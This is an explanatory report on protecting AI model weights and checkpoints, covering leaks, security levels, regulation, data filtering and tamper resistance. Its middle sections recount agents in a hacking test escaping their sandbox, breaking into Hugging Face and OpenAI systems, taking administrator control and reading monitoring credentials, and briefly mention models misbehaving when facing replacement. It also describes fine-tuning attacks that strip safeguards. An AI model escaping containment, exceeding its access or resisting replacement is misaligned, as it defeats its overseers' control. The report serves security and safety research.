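In three of the four cases, the leak came through people the developer had given access to. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies could probably use Mythos Preview, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also inferred that China must already have it, but his only evidence was the ease of the first breach.

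The consequences depended mostly on what the developer had handed over. Meta and Mistral had given out files, so one careless or disloyal recipient was enough for them to lose control of the model permanently. Anthropic's partners could only send prompts to a model on a server, so Anthropic could still shut the intruders out. A developer that wants outside experts to test a helpful-only model has a strong reason to give them only this kind of access.

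### What OpenAI's own agents reached

The most detailed account of an intrusion into a leading lab is OpenAI's own. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, in an environment that was not supposed to have internet access. The models worked as agents and, according to OpenAI (2026), were set up to refuse hacking tasks less often. They escaped, broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test, and separately broke into OpenAI's internal systems. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

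OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how far the agents got inside the company. They repeatedly took administrator control of the internal service that supplied software packages to research jobs, and in mid-July they copied one of its signing keys to an outside site. On 19 July, they became administrators of a research cluster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this cluster as supporting the virtual machines that agents worked in. The agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool, and opened connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet.

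OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand and was monitoring it, but people didn't act on what they saw. In late May, a team noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 27 June an alert led staff to the agents' activity, and the people on call decided that the test could continue. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37.

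OpenAI hasn't reported that any weights left the company, but it hasn't explicitly ruled this out. Its closest statement is that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. The cluster ran the agents' virtual machines. OpenAI doesn't say that it stored weights, or whether any of the secrets would have given access to a system that did.

Weights probably did not leave OpenAI. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, and weights would not have helped them. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 megabytes, and the agents were downloading it from outside. The checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b is about 90 times larger. This conclusion relies on OpenAI's own investigation, though outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike validated its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) could not check the conclusion in *Brief independent investigation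 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, because their review focused on the attack on Hugging Face and excluded the later break-in at OpenAI.

By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down every job that used the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July, it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

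The company had mobilised teams from every department and was looking for exactly this kind of file, yet it needed six more days to find that last checkpoint, which was still in use and generating a little traffic. A saved copy that no job is using would generate none and could be harder to find.

OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations. It also began "rekeying" the checkpoints, which presumably means encrypting them under new keys. As of the August report, it had not reported finishing this. New keys make sense after an intruder has read hundreds of secrets, but they protect only the copies OpenAI still holds.

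### Thefts that nobody announces

The three leaks of weights became public because someone posted the files. A government that stole a checkpoint to use it, or a company that stole one to learn from it, would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The public record therefore gives only a minimum number of thefts and, as with the secret ciphers, we can't use it to calculate how often they happen.

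Companies may also keep a theft quiet. In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and executives told staff but not the public. Companies can also take a long time to notice a theft. US prosecutors said that the Google engineer Linwei Ding began copying confidential files about AI chips and software in May 2022, and that Google didn't discover this until December 2023. Those files weren't weights, but they came from one of the best-defended companies in the industry.

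A developer that has found no sign of theft has learned something, but how much depends on its monitoring. Suppose it starts with a 10% suspicion that someone has copied a checkpoint, and its monitoring would catch half of such thefts. If the monitoring finds nothing, the probability of an undetected theft is

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

With monitoring that catches nine thefts in ten, it falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the detection rate because it can't count the thefts it missed. Test intrusions are probably the best substitute. A developer could ask a trusted team to try to copy a harmless file the size of a checkpoint, and see whether anyone stopped them.

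### Security levels

The most widely used scale for the security of weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published in 2024 for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 kinds of attack and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Illustrative resources for one operation |
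|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
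| SL5 | Those organisations' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The measures become much stricter as the levels rise. Nevo and colleagues recommended gathering all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and preparing for disloyal staff. They thought no developer could yet reach the fifth level, and that getting there would take years and need help from governments.

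Labs mostly describe the security they are aiming for, and not all of them use RAND's scale. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said they should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. This is roughly RAND's third level without some of the protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly the second level for models that could give serious help with biological or computer attacks, and the fourth for models that could automate AI research.

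OpenAI bases its security requirements on what a model can do. In August 2026, it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest category for hacking. OpenAI defines that category partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It said it had strengthened its security controls to match.

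None of these statements rules out theft by a determined state. A developer whose safety case assumes that no helpful-only checkpoint will leak is therefore assuming either that states won't try to steal one or that those that succeed won't misuse it or pass it on. The second assumption is more plausible for some states than others.

### Encryption and protected hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a checkpoint in storage but not while the model is running. Newer hardware can narrow that gap through confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the working copy in a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. Before it receives the decryption key, the hardware has to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. This would help against an intruder who, like OpenAI's agents, gains administrator access but doesn't control the design of the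 chips.

The approved software can still contain a flaw, and anyone authorised to change it could make it release the weights. Physical access is another weakness. The 2025 project TEE.fail defeated protections on current Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required handling the server, so confidential computing works best in a data centre with locks, guards and records of who touched each machine.

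Developers can also take advantage of a checkpoint's size by limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold it, as Anthropic's 2025 measures did. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 16 days instead of 19 minutes, and the transfer would look strange throughout. This gives the developer time to respond, but staff may not act on a warning. OpenAI's staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

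### AI models as intruders

RAND defined its security levels in 2024 partly by how many skilled people an attacker could afford. That measure is quickly becoming outdated as AI models get better at cyberattacks. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network in April 2026. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the next best model completed 16 steps on average.

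OpenAI's models have also quickly become better at hacking. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On tests of carrying out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from failed steps, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, it rose from 17% to 39%.

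These results don't show that a model could steal weights from a leading lab. Neither of OpenAI's models solved any challenge in Irregular's most difficult category, and a criminal using them through OpenAI's service would also have to get past the company's safeguards.

Defenders have the same tools. OpenAI has used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for flaws since the incident, and it plans to have agents attack its defences continuously. A well-run lab may benefit more than attackers do, because it can repair a flaw everywhere at once and an attacker has to find one that remains. But a developer can't assume that security good enough for a checkpoint in 2025 is good enough for the same checkpoint today, because the models that could help an attacker have improved.

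### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how they can comply. A developer that signs the Code promises to protect a model adequately against theft and unauthorised release throughout its life, until the developer has published the weights for download or securely deleted them. The Code's measures include an internal register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. OpenAI's late discovery on 29 July shows why such a register is useful and why a developer has to check it against what is actually on its machines.

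A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would then gain little that the public doesn't already have.

The duty ends when the developer publishes "its parameters", meaning the model's weights. The wording doesn't settle whether a developer that releases an aligned model must still protect a base model it keeps private. The developer could argue that it has published the model and owes the earlier checkpoint no further protection. A regulator could reply that the base model's weights are different numbers that remain unpublished. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, at least where the base model can do something dangerous that the released one can't.

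Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's security duty is mandatory. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and uncertainty. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported the Code when it came out, but Meta refused to sign. CSET also criticised the Code for requiring companies to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only in some circumstances. An outsider may therefore know that a developer has promised to protect its checkpoints but be unable to judge how well it does so.

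California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers have to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. They can choose their own measures, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including failing to follow their framework.

The two sets of rules differ on thefts that have not yet caused harm. California requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a stolen checkpoint before anyone had misused it might therefore have no duty to report the theft under that provision. Signatories of the EU Code promise to report within five days any serious security breach that involves the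 theft of weights. The European approach suits checkpoints better, because officials can do more if they are warned before harm occurs, for instance by asking gene-synthesis companies to screen orders more carefully.

### How copies add up

A register matters because every extra copy is another chance for something to go wrong. If each copy has the same yearly probability p of leaking, and leaks are independent of one another, then

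chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(copies × years)

Even if each copy is unlikely to leak, a leak becomes likely when there are enough copies. If each copy had a 1% chance of leaking each year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 22% with five copies and 63% with twenty.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the same calculation shows when they change:

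| Assumption about the yearly risk | 5 copies, 5 years | 20 copies, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for each copy, independent | 22% | 63% |
| 1% for all copies together | 5% | 5% |
| 1% for each copy in the first year, doubling every year, independent | 81% | Over 99% |

Real copies fall somewhere between the first two rows. Twenty copies in one data centre, under the same administrators and passwords, mostly share a single risk. OpenAI's agents, for example, found hundreds of secrets for other systems through administrator access to one cluster. The risks to copies at twenty different companies are closer to independent. Sharing a risk doesn't make it safe to keep copies together, because the cause of that risk, such as a weak password, may also raise it above 1%. The third row allows for attacks getting cheaper, though a developer that keeps improving its defences could offset some or all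 of the increase in risk.

Treating every copy as equally risky hides how much of the total risk can come from one copy. Suppose four copies are in well-guarded storage, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, and a fifth is with an outside partner, with a 5% chance. The average is still about 1% per copy, and the chance that at least one leaks within five years is 24%. Without the partner's copy, it drops to 2%. Removing that copy lowers the risk more than any improvement to the other four could, which is consistent with the LLaMA and miqu leaks.

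Weights may also not need to stay secret for five years. If equally capable open-weight models appear after two, a later leak adds little danger. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak in those two years is about 10% with five copies and 33% with twenty. These figures don't measure how much harm a leak would do. A 10% chance would be alarming for a model that could help a novice cause an epidemic, but not for a mediocre image generator.

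### Deleting checkpoints or keeping them

Deletion is the only way for a developer to reduce a copy's future risk to zero without publishing the weights. It also ends the developer's duty under the EU Code to protect those weights. Most intermediate checkpoints are easy to delete because a developer has little use for them once the training run succeeds.

Other checkpoints remain useful. Researchers may want to find out when in training a dangerous behavior appeared, or they may need the original helpful-only model to settle doubts that a new test raises about an old safety result. Investigators may need a model that has misbehaved. OpenAI isolated the research model behind the July incident and has not announced deleting it. Several state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios, and a company under investigation would be unwise to erase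 files that might be evidence.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers, the possibility that models have interests that matter morally, and tests in which Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement.

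Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers released models and important internal ones, so the company could keep it and still delete nearly all of the checkpoints saved during training. The promise also doesn't require many copies. A developer could keep one encrypted copy offline and divide the key among five people, so that any three of them could restore the model but no one person could steal it. Helpful-only models that staff use heavily are more difficult, because such a promise may cover them and they are among the most dangerous files a lab has.

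Keeping only one copy is also risky, because a fire, a failed disk or a lost key could make the weights unrecoverable. Two offline copies in different places would remove most of that risk. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak over five years is 10% with two copies, compared with 63% with twenty. However, a developer with twenty copies would have to find the other eighteen to get down to two.

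## Safeguards built in from the start of training

Developers only have to guard or delete checkpoints that can do something dangerous. A safeguard protects only the checkpoints saved after the developer applies it. Safety training comes late in a run, so it leaves most of the run's checkpoints unprotected, though the earliest are fairly harmless because the model has learned little by then.

If the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data from the first step, no checkpoint from that run learns from it, so there is no unsafe earlier checkpoint to hide. In the earlier formula, compliance rate × accuracy, safety training lowers the compliance rate, which goes back up as soon as someone uses an earlier checkpoint. Filtering instead lowers the accuracy of every checkpoint, including any helpful-only version the lab makes later. A safety claim based on the model's lack of knowledge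 can therefore still hold after the checkpoints are published, as long as outsiders can't easily supply the missing knowledge.

The filter has to cover every stage of training. If a developer filters the pretraining data but adds unfiltered scientific papers in a middle stage, the model can learn the removed material from them, and every later checkpoint may be dangerous.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

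The most detailed public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to produce models that knew nothing useful about biological weapons. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions concern topics such as virus genetics and bioterrorism but avoid the most hazardous details.

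The filter had two stages. The researchers first had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then check whether the remaining documents really concerned the unwanted subjects. An article on food safety that mentions pathogens might pass this second check. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

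O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, which came to 8.4% in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5% there. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models received as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

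A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining, lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

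The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to attempts to restore the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

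Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage a hundred training steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and documents on real weapons should be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but the researchers say nobody yet has a good understanding of how the effort of collecting such data relates to its effect on a model.

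The team published its models, including the unfiltered one, which was weaker than models already available, but withheld the documents that the filter had removed. Filtering gathers dangerous documents in one place, which could save an attacker much of the work of finding training material. A developer that filters its data has no dangerous checkpoint to protect, but it should delete or guard the documents it removes.

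### Missing knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another AI model. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. A model with web search could find such passages itself.

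The researchers point out that a person who can search for the passage doesn't need the model to find it, so the extra danger may be limited. That is reassuring for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, notice which ones matter and combine them into a plan. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using a supplied passage, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

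### What frontier labs have disclosed

Anthropic has published figures from an experiment of its own. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and then training medium-sized models from scratch. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing alone would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

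(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filter did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, science, code or prose, but two-thirds of the measured weapons knowledge remained, and the team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work. The team also found that a classifier can perform better in testing than in use. Of its six classification methods, the most accurate on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so the team used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. The team suspected that real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

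To measure the filter's effect, Anthropic had to train a matching unfiltered model for each filtered one. Such a comparison creates the kind of checkpoint that filtering is meant to avoid. A developer can limit this problem by comparing only models too small to be dangerous, but it then has to assume that the result holds for its large model.

For its released gpt-oss models, OpenAI reused the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o, its flagship model in 2024. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. A model can still learn a great deal from the data that remained. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's own researchers as finding the filtering ineffective.

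It is hard to tell why Deep Ignorance's filter worked so much better, because model cards often omit how much data developers removed and how much computing they spent on filtering. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering, but none had precisely described what it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a frontier model's early checkpoints are harmless just because its developer says it filtered the data.

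### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. During training, they either hid the medical tokens from the model or let it read them without training it to predict them.

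The effect grew with model size. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but they also lost slight knowledge of biology. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which is training intended to erase knowledge.

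Rathi and Radford also found that a model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject it hardly knows. After refusal training, the model that had never seen the medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused anything else. A developer can therefore filter the data and still add safety training, although the document-filtered model often refused ordinary questions as well.

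Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made their filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but the model would then lose some useful knowledge.

### Confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls where it stores what it learns. Ordinary training calculates a small change to each weight that would improve the model's predictions. These changes are called gradients, and any text can alter any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking some of the changes depending on the text, so that text on a chosen subject mainly alters a chosen region of the network, which the developer can later delete.

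Anthropic's fellowship programme for outside researchers supported a refined version, selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserved a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treated three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Learns | Works normally but doesn't learn |
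| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Learns |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Learns | Learns |

The reserved part is switched off for harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to process that text without it. At the end of training, the researchers set all the reserved weights to zero.

The effect in the third row gives the method its advantage over filtering. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it tends to absorb what the model learns from unlabelled examples on the same subject. In one test, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and then deleted the reserved part to remove the Spanish. Afterwards, the model knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from one million tokens. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have let the model learn from all of them.

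Shilov and colleagues also trained a masked model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a strictly filtered model, whose training data excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had gone through unlearning required 13 million. The masked model kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the filtered one, but took about 5% more computing to reach a given level of general knowledge.

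*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off removed most of the benefit of training on its subject. With four modules, one training run can provide 16 combinations of abilities, whereas filtering would need a new run for each. The modules closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. With half the training data unlabelled, the modules removed knowledge considerably better than filtering did.

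### The version before removal

A model trained with a removable part is dangerous until someone removes that part. Every checkpoint from late in the run contains both the general abilities and the hazardous knowledge, so this approach loses the timing advantage of filtering. The developer can recover it only by deleting the removable part from every saved copy. OpenAI's difficulty in finding its last active checkpoint in July suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

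Many developers won't want to delete the complete model. Shilov and colleagues present having two versions as a benefit, because trusted researchers could use the complete model while everyone else gets the reduced one. But the complete model must then be kept secret, just like a helpful-only checkpoint, and a safety claim about the public version would fail if the complete model leaked.

A secret module may also be easier to steal than a whole model. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, each module held about 6% as many weights as the whole model. At that proportion, a module for a model with 70 billion weights would take up under 9 gigabytes. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit connection in little more than a minute, compared with 19 minutes for the full model. If the rest of the model is already public, the thief needs only the module. A developer that releases the reduced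 version as open weights should therefore guard the module as carefully as it would guard the whole model.

The problem is clearest when the separation happens after pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took finished models and moved hazardous knowledge into new sections that could be cut out. For a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, it rose to only 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for the best competing method. These results are impressive for the altered model, but anyone can still download the original. A developer could use the method before its first release, but would still have to hide the checkpoint it started from.

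### Knowledge, skills and attitudes

Filtering seems to work best on facts that appear in relatively few documents. It has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, among other measures. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that being rude or complying with harmful requests doesn't require precise information, as explaining a laboratory technique does, so leaving out some examples of bad behaviour doesn't make it hard to learn.

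Hacking falls in between. It depends partly on facts about particular flaws, but also on programming and debugging, which developers want their models to learn. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence in computer security as an open problem. Roland and colleagues did isolate cybersecurity papers, and Jin and colleagues lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about hacking, but these experiments measured knowledge of the subject, not the ability to break into systems. Persuasion would probably be harder still to remove, because people try to persuade in almost every kind of writing. None of these studies tried to remove it.

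Removing a narrow topic may fail even when the topic is scientific. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field has produced more durable results than filtering out a niche topic. This makes it harder to remove only the few facts that matter for weapons while keeping the rest of biology.

### Could a capable model work out the rest?

Models sometimes learn more than their training data seems to contain. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from the small amount of French in its English training pages. They worry that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the little that slips through a filter, or from a few examples in a prompt.

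The experiments so far point the other way, since filtering became more effective as models grew. But the models were small, and the attempts to restore the missing knowledge varied greatly:

| Study | Weights in the model | Subject removed | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | 305 million tokens on the subject |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Enough to match an unfiltered model |
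| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million biology tokens, enough to match an unfiltered model |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | About half a million tokens on the subject |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion | Biology and hacking knowledge | 250 million tokens of ordinary data |

Only the last row involves a model that people would use for serious work, and its developers had trained it on the hazardous material before Jin's team moved it. None of these studies tested whether a frontier model that had never seen the material could reconstruct it by reasoning for hours from general chemistry and biology. Human scientists worked out these facts, so a sufficiently capable model presumably could too. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to reason its way to an answer gives monitors more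 to notice. That monitoring works only while the model runs on the developer's servers.

### What defenders would lose

Vaccine researchers need to know about dangerous viruses, and a model without that knowledge can't help them much. The filtering experiments give little evidence of how large this loss would be. The Deep Ignorance models kept their scores on school and college biology, but they would have been too weak to be much use to a specialist even without a filter.

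One remedy is to train a second version for approved users. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes from the early part of training, so a developer could start from the filtered model and add the missing material without repeating the whole run. They expected doing this to remain expensive for an attacker. Removable modules would do the same more flexibly. Either way, the developer again has dangerous weights to keep secret, although it can make far fewer copies of them than of the public model.

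O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to avoid the second set of weights. A filtered model can still use information it reads, so a developer could connect it to a restricted library of papers when an approved scientist is using it. If an account is stolen, the developer can close it, and if the model's weights leak, the library doesn't leak with them. The open-book test showed that this works for multiple-choice questions about a single abstract. It may not work for designing a vaccine, because a model that has only just read about a subject may reason about it less well than one trained on it throughout.

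## Hardening after pretraining, worst-case testing and defences outside the model

Once a developer has trained a model on dangerous material, it is too late to filter that material out. The developer can instead try to harden the model so that outsiders can't easily restore the dangerous behaviour by changing the weights. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard, such as refusing harmful requests, survive further training by others. Unlearning is meant to erase the dangerous knowledge.

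### What hardening tries to make expensive

Nobody expects hardening to hold for ever. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the job burdensome. Researchers often measure that burden in training steps. One step is a single update to the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. Since a sensible attacker will take the quickest route,

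resistance = the fewest steps that any attack needs to restore the dangerous behaviour

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks, and each new attack can only lower the number of steps a safeguard appears to withstand. If a team reports that its safeguard withstood 500 steps, the team found no attack that broke it in fewer, but someone else still might.

The hardened model also has to remain useful. Replacing its weights with random numbers would defeat every attack but destroy its abilities, so researchers report general ability alongside resistance.

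Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which they presented as the first method to give a language model strong resistance. TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the model, then adjusts the weights so that their attacks achieve less. The researchers assumed that an attacker couldn't afford a large fraction of the cost of pretraining, since anyone who could might simply train an unprotected model. They tested TAR on Meta's Llama 3 8B with up to 26 attacks, typically lasting 500 steps. The biosecurity results, in percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, looked very promising:

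| Version of the model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attacks | Biosecurity after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Guessing would score 25%. The earlier method hid the knowledge well until someone attacked the model, while TAR kept most of it out of reach even then. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 13 points. It protected refusals less well. After tampering, prompts designed to get round them worked 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those used in training.

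### How well hardening works now

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. An automated grader scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

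For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered the model's general knowledge score by at most a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could look successful while ruining the model. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 became highly compliant, but its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been much less useful to an attacker.

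TAR did slightly better than the other defences. The published TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but even before any tampering it scored only about 18% on a difficult general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Some of this drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against an attack deliberately limited to few steps and little harmful data. In the best case, careful tuning of a defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may therefore stop a half-hearted attacker or someone who weakens the safeguards by accident, but it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

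Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. In preliminary tests, two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with. The tests covered only refusals, so they don't show how well models resist tampering when they lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

Methods that try to remove knowledge after pretraining also have a poor record. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that further training restored more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly erased. Defenders often report that their methods resist harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other researchers' tests, according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods resist only several hundred steps. Even several thousand steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and cost tens of dollars, apart from the work of finding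 suitable training material. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that current defences are also vulnerable to simpler attacks than the ones they were designed to resist.

### Removing information is no guarantee

Removing a model's information about a subject doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to teach it again, so a developer can't certify that the model is resistant just by measuring how much information was removed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can behave identically and contain the same amount of information about a subject, yet relearn it at very different speeds. The paper also gives a simple mathematical example in which no information remains and the ability returns in one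 step.

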